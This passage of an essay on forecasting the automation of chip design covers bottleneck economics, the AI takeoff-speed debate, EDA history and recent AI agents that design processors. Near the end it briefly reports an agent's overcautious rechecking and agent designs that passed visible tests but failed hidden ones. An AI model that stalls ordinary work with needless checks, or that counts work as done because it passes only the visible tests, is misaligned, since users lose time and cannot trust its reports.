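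The team could have prepared for this by asking the engineer less often. If the tool worked alone for 100 rounds between decisions, they would complete about 300 rounds in a working day. Automating the decision would then raise the number to about 1,400, less than a fivefold gain. This works only if the tool can do useful work for 100 rounds without guidance.

Some work can't wait for a person. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second, so a driver who may have to take over at any moment must watch the road the whole time, and the automation saves them little effort. A chip layout can sit on a disk overnight until an engineer has time for it, so in this respect people can fill gaps in design much more easily than in driving.

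The value of an unfinished result also depends on whether people can finish it. A program that answers nine in ten customer questions is useful because staff can answer the rest. A chip layout that fails its timing checks is worthless to the factory but valuable to engineers who know how to repair it. If the company has dismissed those engineers, or the layout is too strange for them to understand, it loses most of its value.

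### Why money goes to the bottleneck

Even a skill that improves smoothly can suddenly become valuable. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve a little at a time until one can reach the next island. By this "payoff threshold" argument, verification software might improve for years with little effect until it becomes reliable enough to approve a chip without human help.

The reply is that people who see a threshold coming will pay to cross it early. Suppose guns became 100 times as useful once their bullets flew at just over 500 metres per second, and today's bullets fly at 100. A gun that passed the threshold could sell for 100 times as much, so manufacturers would spend almost that much more to build one, long before it became cheap to do so. Bullet speed would then jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts sees some support for this in nuclear weapons, which brought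 a huge jump in explosive power per unit of mass but no obvious jump in cost-effectiveness.

For chip design, this suggests that the last skill to be automated will be expensive at first. If it made projects 11 times faster, as in the ten-skill example, a developer might supply it early by having a model make thousands of attempts and discarding nearly all of them. Only companies with a lot at stake would pay for that. Others would follow as the price fell, so the effect on the industry would be spread over several years.

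Investors can smooth a jump in this way only if they know what is missing and money can buy it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that people seem not to have realized nuclear weapons were possible until it was worth trying to build them on a huge scale. Chip companies are less likely to be surprised, because they know how much of their time goes into verification. But money can do little to shorten the years an architect waits to learn whether customers like a design.

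*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models one way bottlenecks attract resources without anyone planning it. In the model, a machine's productivity at a task is f × D^η, where D is the amount of data from earlier work on the task, f is how much machines gain from such data, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. At η = 0.5, for example, four times the data doubles productivity. D grows every time a person or a machine does the task, so workers gradually train the machines that replace them.

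In the version where data from one task doesn't help with others, machines eventually take over all tasks if

e ≤ 1/η

where e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Since η is below 1, any economy with an elasticity of 1 or less meets the condition, including one with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. In such an economy, producers keep doing the tasks that machines find hard, and this work generates the data that machines lack. If e is above the limit, production can concentrate on tasks that machines already do well, and automation can stall. Weak links therefore keep data flowing to the skills that need it, even while they hold back output.

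When e is below the limit, the gap in machine productivity between easy and hard tasks also stops growing. Suppose machines gain twice as much from the same data in one task as in another, and e and η are both 0.5. In the long run, machines are about 2.5 times as productive at the easier task.

Full automation can still take very long. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If it were inversely proportional to time, going from 10% to 5% would take as long as it took to reach 10%. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people do them more cheaply. Farboodi and colleagues also find that when tasks are poor enough substitutes to meet the condition, the market puts too little machine capacity into the bottlenecks. A firm that works on a task with little data creates data that benefits everyone, but it ignores this benefit when deciding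 what to produce.

This is a theoretical result, and chip design fits the model only partly. Verification teams produce detailed records of errors and repairs, but these are as secret as the designs, and they don't cover situations that nobody thought to test. However, data from one task can help with another. Farboodi and colleagues show that if such benefits link every task to every other, even through long chains, machines eventually take over all tasks whatever the values of e and η. General AI models make such links more likely. But if the links are strong within one group of tasks and weak elsewhere, automation can advance quickly in that group and lag in the rest.

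In a variant of the payoff argument, a machine might suddenly become far more valuable when it goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better, because people do most of the world's work. AI Impacts replies that people differ in skill and that a machine's advantage differs from task to task, so there is no single point at which machines overtake people. How long the overtaking takes depends on how fast machines improve. If the best engineers in a field are four times as productive as the weakest, machines that improve by 20% a year take nearly eight years to go from matching the weakest to matching the best, while machines that double in productivity every year take two.

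### Changing the work so that the skill matters less

Companies can also change the product. If machines can't yet repair difficult timing problems, a team can often accept a slower clock, leave wider safety margins, or use ready-made blocks that other companies have tested. These choices make the chip slower or larger, or add licence fees. The maker of a washing-machine controller may not mind, but the maker of a leading AI processor would lose its customers. Machines should therefore be able to complete simple chips on their own well before demanding ones. Across the industry, the share of chips they complete on their own would rise gradually, even if it jumped for each type of chip.

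People's jobs can also change. In Gans's model, automation can widen a job when running the machine takes knowledge that the worker already has. For example, an RTL designer who knows what a circuit is for might take over running the software that writes its tests. AI can also shift the boundaries between jobs without automating any task, by helping people take on each other's work.

Such help can itself cause a jump. In the second row of the table, machines have mastered steps 1 and 3, but handovers take so long that nobody uses the machines. If software that summarises the history of a design cut each handover from 11 hours to three, human work would fall from 40 hours to 26. A forecaster who tracked only the project's four skills would miss this change, because machines would have gained none of them.

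In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that companies will often choose never to automate the last part of a task. Good accuracy can be fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, because extra data, computing power and model size bring diminishing returns. Each improvement also leaves less human work for the next one to save. At some point, paying a person to handle the remaining cases is cheaper than automating them.

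In a simplified example, a company pays someone $100,000 a year for a task, and a model with 90% accuracy would save 90% of that work. The model costs $500 to develop, and every tenfold cut in errors multiplies that cost by 100. Going from 90% to 99% would save the company another $9,000 a year but cost about $50,000, so a company that expects to replace the model within a year or two stops at 90%. If 1,000 companies share the model, the same step saves them $9 million a year, far more than it costs. Going on to 99.9% would cost about $5 million and save them only $900,000 a year. About 5,500 companies would have to share the model for that step to pay for itself within a year.

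Li and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this reasoning to computer vision, using 420 tasks in 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 experts. When each firm pays for its own system, automation makes economic sense for about 11% of the wages paid for these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. This percentage rises sharply when the whole economy shares the cost. The cost of general AI models is shared in this way, so the 11% is a poor guide to how much design work companies will automate.

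The argument is also based only on the wages that automation saves, but removing the last person may bring much larger gains. In the layout loop, automating the engineer's decision saves one salary and allows 90 times as many rounds. A company racing to release a chip might pay far more than a salary for that. Partial automation is therefore most likely to last where people and the machine work on separate cases, and least likely where the machine has to wait for people.

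### One missing piece or many small ones

Researchers have had a similar argument about AI as a whole. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that AI developers might lack one key insight for a long time while everything else improved. The final breakthrough could then take AI directly from below human level to far above it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, compared general intelligence to a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear.

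Yudkowsky's main evidence is that chimpanzees share most of their DNA with humans but have had far less effect on the world. He concludes that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95% of the effect of one with all 20. He also expects rules and slow institutions to limit what earlier systems can achieve. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months.

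The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks that intelligence consists of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge. If so, no single piece would matter very much, and progress would be gradual. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the AI researcher Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor in this debate. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one with almost as large an effect.

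Christiano also expected that by the time people leave a process altogether, they would be improving the result only modestly, so their departure would bring only a modest gain. Yudkowsky objected that this poorly described how cars replaced horses, or how computers stopped needing people's help to play Go.

Who is right depends on what the last people in the process are doing. If they polish work that would be acceptable without them, Christiano's description fits. If they perform an essential step at human speed, as in the ten-skill example, automating that step can bring a very large gain. In chip design, the engineer who adjusts a working layout to save a little power is polishing, while the one who decides whether the design is ready for tape-out may be performing an essential step.

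The evidence from chimpanzees is weaker for chip design than for intelligence in general. Christiano replies that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees good at science or technology, whereas developers want every version of an AI system to be useful. Chip companies likewise have good reason to buy software that does part of the work. But Yudkowsky's point about the 19 ideas applies to any product that needs all its parts, including a chip. Smooth progress therefore requires someone to supply the missing part until software can.

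The two sides are closer than the debate suggests. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He also accepts that a jump would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research for a long time and then changed their minds. Gradual progress depends on people using the partial systems, and laws, habits or distrust can prevent that.

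### How often technology has jumped

Both general replies in the 2018 review rely on history. The review claimed that jumps worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare, and it had verified only about five. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 technological trends and measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Twenty trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 had a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the past.

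Grace concluded that large jumps are more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. On average, clear jumps of more than a century's progress made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend and 14% of its total progress. The 2018 claim was therefore too strong, and so was the first reply to the uneven-skills argument, because that reply depended on the claim.

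The ten-year threshold also excludes jumps that would matter a lot in chip design. In the ten-skill example, the last skill takes a project from 9.2 to 100 times its original speed in one year. At the average growth rate of the previous nine years, this would have taken 9.7 years, so the jump counts as 8.7 years. At the ninth year's rate, when the speed nearly doubled, it counts as only 2.7 years. Either way, an elevenfold gain falls below the threshold. The study's finding that chess programs had no jump of more than ten years is therefore weak evidence of smooth progress in AI, where four or five years is a long time.

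AI Impacts found most of the jumps in product features, such as the size of ships. The 16 trends in such features averaged two jumps each of more than a century of progress. Six other trends measured how well a product did its main job, and none had a jump that large. This fits the gun example, in which investment smooths progress in what buyers care about most. But six trends are not many, and some of the 16 overlap, since several record the heights of the same buildings.

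The 2018 review also excluded measures that are rising from zero, because every new measure starts with such a jump. The number of chips designed by machines alone is one such measure. AI Impacts would instead look at a broader measure that people were already improving, such as the time or cost of a finished design. If engineers had been doing the steps that machines couldn't do, and doing them well, that measure might hardly change when the first fully automatic chip appeared.

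The closest historical parallel to a missing skill is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes became faster every year without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because they lacked the range. When they had enough range, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record reflected 16 years of progress in aeroplane speed all at once.

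In other trends, progress has sometimes sped up after a jump. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Amdahl's law suggests that design could also progress faster once people are no longer needed for any essential skill.

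Some jumps were also predictable. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is travelling at thousands of miles per hour when its engines stop. Grace points out that anyone who tracked rocket speeds could have seen rockets gaining on aeroplanes and forecast the jump before any rocket had the necessary range. Similarly, a forecaster of chip design would have to track the skills machines already have as well as the one they lack, because the existing skills determine how large the jump will be.

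## How chip design was automated one step at a time

Chip design is a useful test of these arguments because engineers automated its sub-skills separately, over more than half a century. At first people did almost everything by hand. They worked at drafting tables and cut the pattern for each layer of a chip out of rubylith, a red film (Electronic Design, *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity*, 2002). IBM was an early user of computers for this work. By 1966 its engineers could draw a circuit on a screen and have software check it for errors and convert it into mask patterns (Computer History Museum, *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs*).

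### Each tool exposed the next bottleneck

Circuit simulation automated calculations that engineers had done with pencil and paper. SPICE, a 1973 program from the University of California, Berkeley, calculates how the voltages and currents in a circuit change over time. In *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016) recall that such programs could handle only a few hundred transistors at once. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 had 6,000, so engineers could simulate pieces of it but not the whole.

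In the same decade, layouts became too complicated for paper, so draftsmen stored them in computers, and software took over much of the checking people had done by eye. But people still drew the transistors. Lattin (1979), in *VLSI Design Methodology*, reported that a layout designer at Intel managed five to ten transistors a day, including corrections. At that rate, a chip with well over 100,000 transistors, which factories would be able to make by 1982, would take 60 person-years to lay out and another 60 to debug.

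Lattin proposed changing the design so that it needed less drawing. A designer can draw one small pattern and have the computer copy it many times, as in a memory. The 8080 contained 1.06 transistors for each one that someone had drawn, and the 8086 of 1978 contained 4.4. Lattin calculated that a ratio between 10 and 20 would cut the 60 person-years of layout to about five. In 1982, Intel released the 80286, a processor with 134,000 transistors.

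By then the logic had become hard to get right. For the 80286, Intel's engineers first wrote an RTL model that a computer could run, then translated it into transistors by hand and compared the two in simulation. This let them test the logic early, but the translation was slow and they had to make every change in both versions.

Intel first used automatic placement and wiring in a processor with the 386 of 1985. It did so for most of the control logic, the circuits that determine which operation happens when. A Berkeley program called TimberWolf placed the gates by simulated annealing. It made random changes to the layout and kept the improvements, but also accepted some changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre layout. The layout designers could then concentrate on the blocks where hand work helped most, much as in Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism.

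Logic synthesis, which automates the translation of RTL into gates, also began on the 386. For the 486 of 1989, Intel combined it with placement and wiring, so that software turned the RTL for the control logic into a finished layout. Gelsinger and colleagues say that this required a type of transistor circuit that suited standard gates, a precise language for RTL, and the synthesis software. None of these alone could have transformed productivity. The 486 had more than four times as many transistors as the 386, and a team of about 100 people designed it. Without the new tools, Intel would have needed a much larger team.

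People still designed the datapath, the circuits that do the arithmetic, and on the Pentium of 1993 this became the bottleneck. Some training and new software tripled the productivity of datapath layout within weeks. Another new program proved mathematically that the hand-made circuits matched the RTL, so nobody had to write tests for that any more. Engineers still had to check whether the RTL did what its designers wanted, and the simulations for this came to use more than 80% of Intel's design computing.

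Gelsinger and colleagues built many of these tools and may overrate them, but their account explains the order of events well. Intel always automated whichever task was most laborious at the time. This supports Coey's objection that companies aim their research at bottlenecks. At each level of detail, software could check designs before it could create them. Checking the RTL seems to be an exception, probably because it involves comparing a description with what people had in mind, while the other checks compare two exact descriptions.

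### What the steps were worth

In the 1990s companies turned to reusing blocks from earlier projects or other firms, which spared engineers from designing familiar parts again. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design* (2011), part of a series of forecasts by the chip industry, has the most detailed estimates of how much this and other changes raised designers' output. It lists how many logic gates one designer could complete in a year after each change. At about four transistors per gate, output rose from 16,000 transistors per designer a year in 1990 to 4.8 million in 2009.

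ITRS also estimated that the hardware design of a chip for a portable consumer device cost $25.7 million in 2011, and would have cost $7.7 billion at 1990 productivity. The last column gives the cost at the productivity reached after each step, calculated with the same formula.

| Change | Year | Gates per designer per year | Cost of the 2011 chip at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1990 | 4,000 | $7,708 million |
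| Design teams do their own automatic placement and wiring | 1993 | 5,550 | $5,555 million |
| One engineer takes a block from RTL to layout | 1995 | 9,090 | $3,392 million |
| Reuse of small blocks | 1997 | 40,000 | $771 million |
| Reuse of large blocks | 1999 | 56,000 | $551 million |
| Integrated software from RTL to layout | 2001 | 91,000 | $339 million |
| Integrated verification software | 2003 | 125,000 | $247 million |
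| Modelling at a level above RTL | 2005 | 200,000 | $154 million |
| Reuse of very large blocks | 2007 | 600,000 | $51 million |
| Many identical processor cores on one chip | 2009 | 1,200,000 | $25.7 million |

Productivity rose 300-fold, mostly through copying, which companies found easier than automating design work. The three kinds of reuse and the identical cores together account for a factor of about 37, better software and modelling for a factor of about five, and engineers with broader skills for the remaining factor of 1.6.

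Nobody would have paid for 12,000 designer-years of work on one consumer chip, so the $7.7 billion is not a real saving. Without the new methods, companies would have made simpler chips. The productivity figures are also rough. ITRS took them from the research firm Gartner/Dataquest, and a Japanese industry group put the output of new logic per designer in 1999 at six times Gartner's figure.

*Trends in Functional Verification* (Foster, 2017) reports even larger growth in design productivity, of five orders of magnitude from 1985. It measures productivity as the total number of transistors factories produce divided by the number of electronic engineers. This counts every copy of a chip, so a popular phone would raise the figure even if people designed chips the same way as before.

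### A crisis that did not come

In 1997 the industry expected design to fall far behind manufacturing. The research consortium SEMATECH warned that factories' capabilities were growing by about 40% a year and design productivity by only 20%, as Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis* recounts. At those rates, a company that wanted to use all its transistors would have needed design teams ten times as large after 15 years. The National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997) put the growth in complexity higher, at 60%.

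*Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013) points out that the industry never felt this crisis. Siemens credits better automation and the trade in reusable blocks. According to the ITRS figures, productivity grew by 18% a year from 1990 to 1995, close to SEMATECH's estimate, but by 42% a year from 1995 to 2009. The forecast was wrong because the forecasters extrapolated the earlier rate just as companies were beginning to reuse blocks on a large scale.

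Progress in verification, by contrast, came later than expected. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001) predicted that 2003 would bring an "intelligent testbench", which would divide a design into pieces and run suitable verification tools on each. The 2011 edition lists a simpler set of tools for 2003 and moves the intelligent testbench to 2012. Verification engineers outnumbered designers two to one on microprocessor teams in 2001, and ten years later ITRS wrote that the verification bottleneck had reached "crisis proportions".

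### Verification since 2012

Siemens and the Wilson Research Group survey chip engineers every two years. The figures in the table come from Foster, Siemens, Semiconductor Engineering, Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, and the latest results from Siemens EDA. A dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

| Survey | Project time spent on verification | Projects behind schedule | First silicon works |
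|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 56% | 67% | about 30% |
| 2014 | 56% | 61% | about 30% |
| 2016 | 55% | 69% | about 30% |
| 2020 | – | – | 32% |
| 2022 | – | 66% | 24% |
| 2024 | – | 75% | 14% |
| 2026 | about half | most | 5% |

Verification's share of project time has hardly changed, although a bottleneck skill should take up a growing share as the other skills get faster. One reason is that companies hired more people for it. According to Foster, demand for verification engineers grew three times as fast as demand for designers. Another reason may be that teams stop verifying when the schedule runs out, so too little verification leads to faulty chips instead of longer projects.

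The drop in first-silicon success is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating results from before and after the 2024 recruitment change as equivalent. The 5% is also only about 16 of 320 respondents, many of whom work on processors and AI chips, which are hard to design. But the success rate had already fallen from 32% to 24% under the old recruitment method, and it fell again between the two surveys that used the new one.

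The causes of this decline are less clear. Siemens EDA suggests that more failures now arise where separately verified parts meet. This fits the history of reuse, because engineers who reuse a tested block still have to check that it works with the others. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline is sharpest among carmakers, cloud companies and other firms that used to buy their chips. Inexperienced teams may therefore account for some of it.

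AI has not yet reversed the trend. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of respondents say they use AI or machine learning in verification beyond trials, most often to find the causes of errors and write tests. Only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across the verification process. The survey shows that many teams can adopt a tool for single steps while the results of whole projects get worse, though it can't show how those projects would have done without AI.

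### AlphaChip

Machine learning entered chip design tools gradually. By 2020 it was helping engineers sort real errors from false warnings. The best-known case is AlphaChip, which Google announced in 2020 and described in the journal *Nature* in 2021. It decides where to put a chip's macros, which are large blocks such as memories, before other software places the small gates around them. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, placing macros one at a time and adjusting its choices based on how well the finished layout scores. Google reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts.

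Other researchers could not confirm this. Google released code in 2022, but not all the code and data behind its results, so Cheng, Kahng and colleagues had to reconstruct the rest for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) drew on that study and another to conclude that Google's method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, the technique Intel had used on the 386.

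Google replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and Kahng's team had not run the method properly. Google said the team had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on other chips before it starts on a new one. They had also used a twentieth as many programs to gather experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on chips unlike modern ones. Google added that Markov had co-written the other study without disclosing this.

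The objection about pre-training is serious, because a system that learns from earlier chips loses its main advantage without pre-training. But critics told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the matter by running AlphaChip on public benchmarks, and Google's reply relies heavily on the method's use inside the company. Google's continued use of AlphaChip for its own chips is good evidence that the layouts are at least close to expert level, but weak evidence that they are "superhuman", as the company says.

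Even if Google is right, the effect on whole projects has been small. DatacenterDynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports Google's claim that the method saves thousands of hours of human work on each generation of its AI chips. A team of 200 people works about 500,000 hours in 18 months, so saving 5,000 hours would reduce the work by 1%. The benefit could be larger if better layouts also prevent late timing failures, but Amdahl's law still limits how much speeding up one step can shorten the whole project.

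### Mostly smooth progress

Single design steps sometimes improved abruptly, as when productivity in datapath layout tripled within weeks, but whole projects did not. The largest gain in the ITRS table came from reusing small blocks, which raised productivity 4.4-fold in two years. That equals about five and a half years of progress at the average rate from 1990 to 2011, well short of the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used. The real change was probably even smoother, because ITRS assigns each innovation to a single year, while companies adopted it at different times.

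Chip design met several of the conditions for smooth progress. The skills were automated decades apart, and each tool at first covered only part of a skill. Synthesis, for example, covered the control logic but not the datapath. Most tools were useful as soon as they existed. ITRS notes that design tools can raise productivity even "in isolation", whereas a new manufacturing process works only once all its elements are ready. Synthesis on the 486 was a partial exception because it needed three advances together.

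Habit also slowed adoption. Intel's designers resisted standard gates and automatic layout because these took away their control over details. Such resistance spreads the gains from automation over more years, but it can also lead to a larger gain all at once when people finally accept the new methods.

### Why cheaper design led to bigger chips

Engineers were still needed after these tools took over their work. According to ITRS figures, a chip for a portable device had 3 million gates in 2001 and took 33 designer-years to design. In 2011 such a chip had 49 million gates and took 41 designer-years, because the number of gates grew 16-fold while productivity grew only 13-fold. At 2011 productivity, the 2001 chip would have taken two and a half designer-years.

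Few companies wanted to keep designing the same chip with fewer people. Factories could fit about twice as many transistors on a chip every two years, so a firm that used better tools only to cut its staff would have had to sell an outdated product against rivals' faster ones. The industry's 2001 roadmap, the ITRS, called for design productivity on one class of chip to rise 98-fold by 2016, but for the time to design a new one to fall only from 12 months to nine.

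Reuse had the same effect. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity*, an executive at the design-software company Synopsys said that a chip might have had 20 blocks ten years earlier, with half of them reused, and now had 60, with 70% reused. The number of new blocks therefore rose from ten to 18, even though a larger share was reused. The article also reports that team sizes stayed roughly flat between 2016 and 2020 while chips grew.

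Project length and team size are poor measures of automation for forecasters to use. The hours needed to design the chip of 2001 fell by 92% within a decade, but the hours spent on the chips that companies actually made did not fall. AI could likewise automate much of today's design work without shortening projects, if companies use it to build more ambitious machines.

### The steps that people always did

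Throughout this history, people chose the architecture, wrote the new RTL and decided when a design was ready for tape-out, because software could not. The record therefore covers only the early and middle part of the ten-skill example, where hours saved and assisted speed keep rising while autonomous completion stays at zero. Progress so far should look smooth whether or not a jump comes at the end, so this history gives no direct evidence about the last step.

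A step in chip design can stay manual for a long time. Intel's engineers began the 80286 from a register-transfer level (RTL) description in the early 1980s. Decades later, Gelsinger and colleagues wrote that RTL was still the starting point for processors, with no higher-level synthesis to replace it. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues, whose program found a processor's logic from examples, called writing RTL code by hand the key bottleneck, because all the commercial tools required that code as input.

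In 2011, ITRS expected the sequence to end by 2025 with engineers writing specifications from which software could design and validate a system automatically. It expected this to triple hardware productivity. A threefold gain is modest for automating so much human work, and it implies that people would still have had plenty to do. The AI agents that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens now sell as autonomous engineers still depend on the older tools, according to Downing's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026).

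## AI agents given whole hardware and software designs

When people wrote all the new RTL for a chip and decided how to respond to each failed check, nobody could measure autonomous completion. Language models can now attempt both jobs, and since late 2025 researchers have given AI agents a written brief and asked them for a finished layout. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly writes a file, runs ordinary design software such as a simulator or layout program on it, reads the output and chooses the next step.

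### A processor in 12 hours

Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, designed its small processor in December 2025. The brief, which Krishna and colleagues print in full, is only 219 words long but fixes the instruction set, the connections to memory, the number of stages each instruction passes through and the layout software. It also sets a clock target of 1.6 GHz and a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Verkor gave the agent Spike, a program that simulates processors of this type and so supplies the right result for any test.

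The agent wrote a proposal and reviewed it by tracing instructions through the processor one clock cycle at a time. It then wrote the RTL and a test for each module, joined the modules and compared the whole processor with Spike. At one point, the third value the processor stored was wrong. The agent searched the recorded signals and found that the processor was still executing instructions that a jump should have skipped. Once the tests passed, it produced layouts, read the timing reports and rewrote the RTL to shorten the slowest paths. It took several versions of the design to layout to see which was best.

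The final design reached 1.48 GHz, slightly below the target, and scored close to a 2011 Intel Celeron on a standard test. It is still far from a product, and it leaves out the caches, a processor's fast internal memories. No factory could make the layout as it stands, because the design kit, ASAP7, describes a fictional 7-nanometre process for teaching and research.

Other researchers soon did similar work with fewer resources. Hsu (2026) took a comparable processor from a written specification to a 1.55 GHz layout in two hours and 34 minutes, using one desktop computer and a $200-a-month consumer AI subscription. In *ChipOmni* (2026), an agent added memory, a timer and several standard connections to a small processor and took the result through layout and signoff, with no human help after the start. But all three projects used the open RISC-V instruction set, for which many designs are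 freely available, and the models may have learned from those designs in training.

### An accelerator in 80 hours

Krishna and colleagues call that objection specious, but their second test largely avoids it. In March 2026 Google announced TurboQuant, a way to compress the data that a language model keeps in memory while generating text. Verkor knew of no hardware for it. The company gave Design Conductor 2.0 the TurboQuant references, an existing software version and about a page of instructions. The agent, running on models released in April, took 80 hours to design an accelerator called VerTQ with more than 5,000 arithmetic units. On the software side, it connected a simulation of the circuit to vLLM, a program for running language models.

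VerTQ is laid out for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture, and its clock runs at 125 MHz. The verification was less thorough than a product would need. Because Verkor had few simulation servers, the agent tested the complete language model only on texts of 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the model can handle texts hundreds of times longer. The agent did find a bug in its own work, an approximation of the exponential function that was too inaccurate for some inputs.

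Verkor also published three smaller designs. The table gives approximate running times and language model costs relative to those of the December 2025 processor, which are set to 1.

| Design | What people supplied | Hours | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small processor (first version) | 219-word brief and a reference simulator | 12 | 1 |
| Floating-point adder | Short brief, later a higher speed target | 9 | 2.1 |
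| Adding unit for a network switch | Existing switch and very detailed instructions | 4 | 0.8 |
| Encryption circuit | Short brief, later a second target technology | 48 | 4 |
| VerTQ accelerator | A page of instructions, references and software | 80 | 12 |

The adder is tiny but cost twice as much as the processor, because the agent spent most of its effort on 918,000 tests. The unit for the network switch cost the least, probably because people had already made most of its design decisions. Across the designs, verification and meeting the timing targets used the most tokens. These steps are also the most expensive for human teams. Agents have therefore made them much cheaper, but they are still the most expensive parts of the work.

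### How the weaknesses changed

In the first version, Krishna and colleagues found weaknesses in the agent's engineering. The agent often chose circuits with long signal paths and noticed only when it saw the timing report. It sometimes read RTL as if it were ordinary program code, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines would make a faster circuit. The brief also had to be very exact. When it left out the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor.

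According to Krishna and colleagues, version 2.0 made major progress on all of these and could write its own specifications. Their newer complaints are mostly about how the agent decides what to do and when to stop. It sometimes aimed for too high a clock speed. It could also be overcautious. When someone asked how many floating-point units a design had, it might recheck the whole design for 20 minutes before giving an answer it already had. Human review had become the main bottleneck.

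In both papers, the agent could carry out simple and complicated repairs but misjudged which stage of the design needed one. When the first version missed its timing target, it started rebuilding the processor's pipeline before looking for a simpler explanation. Version 2.0 still proposed complicated changes to the RTL when a small change to a layout script would have been enough.

These lists are a developer's impressions, and Verkor sells the system. The company also chose which designs to publish, so the papers show what the agent can do but not how often it succeeds. Neither paper reports a manufactured chip.

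### How often agents finish

Benchmarks give a better idea of how often agents succeed. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 24 digital tasks and nine analog ones, which involve circuits with continuously varying voltages. The agents had to turn a specification into a physical layout. Independent programs then tested each design's function and checked its layout, including timing and power for digital circuits. Across 396 runs, the agents produced a qualifying design in 25.0% of digital runs and 35.2% of analog runs. The higher figure for analog circuits doesn't show that agents are better at analog design, because the two groups of tasks differ in size and kind.

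Nvidia and ChipAgents, a startup that sells AI for chip design, released a harder test called Build-a-Chip-Bench in October 2026. It starts from a description of what the chip should do and ends with a wired layout. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%. That doesn't necessarily mean the agent finished 16.6% of the chips, so the score isn't directly comparable with the IC-Atlas results. ChipAgents has a commercial reason to show that general models are not enough on their own.

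Both results are far below what Verkor's examples might suggest, but they are compatible with those examples. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time can produce an impressive design if someone runs it enough times and can recognise a good result.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AIChipBench* that a correct design is difficult to recognise. They had four agents make 9,136 attempts at writing RTL, the code that describes a circuit's hardware, for circuits that run small language models. Each attempt aimed either to build a correct design or to speed one up. These circuits store intermediate values and reuse them at later steps, so an early error can stay hidden. In one example they constructed, a memory saves the same result twice when the next part of the circuit is busy. The stored data first goes wrong at the second step, the scores for possible next tokens at the fifth, and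 the chosen token at the sixth. A test that compared only the chosen tokens over the first five steps would miss the error.

In total, 148 of the agents' designs passed every test the agents could see but failed the final, hidden tests. Wang and colleagues also retested 69 designs that had passed the hidden tests, using new inputs and conditions, and 45 failed within the number of steps the original tests had covered. Some designs counted as successes in other benchmarks may also be wrong, depending on how thorough those benchmarks' tests are.

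The agents did far better when test results showed where an error began. One experiment gave agents running the same models two kinds of feedback. One kind showed only that the output was wrong, and the other showed exactly which stored value had gone wrong first. The more precise feedback raised the share of acceptable designs by 25 to 47 percentage points in all 12 combinations of agent and task, and it halved the working time per acceptable design. A company could therefore get agents to complete considerably more work autonomously by building better checks, even if AI models stopped improving.

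OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher overall than its newer GPT-6 Astra, so general AI progress doesn't automatically improve every chip-design skill. The tested models are no longer the newest, so the scores may already be out of date.

### Average, minimum or product

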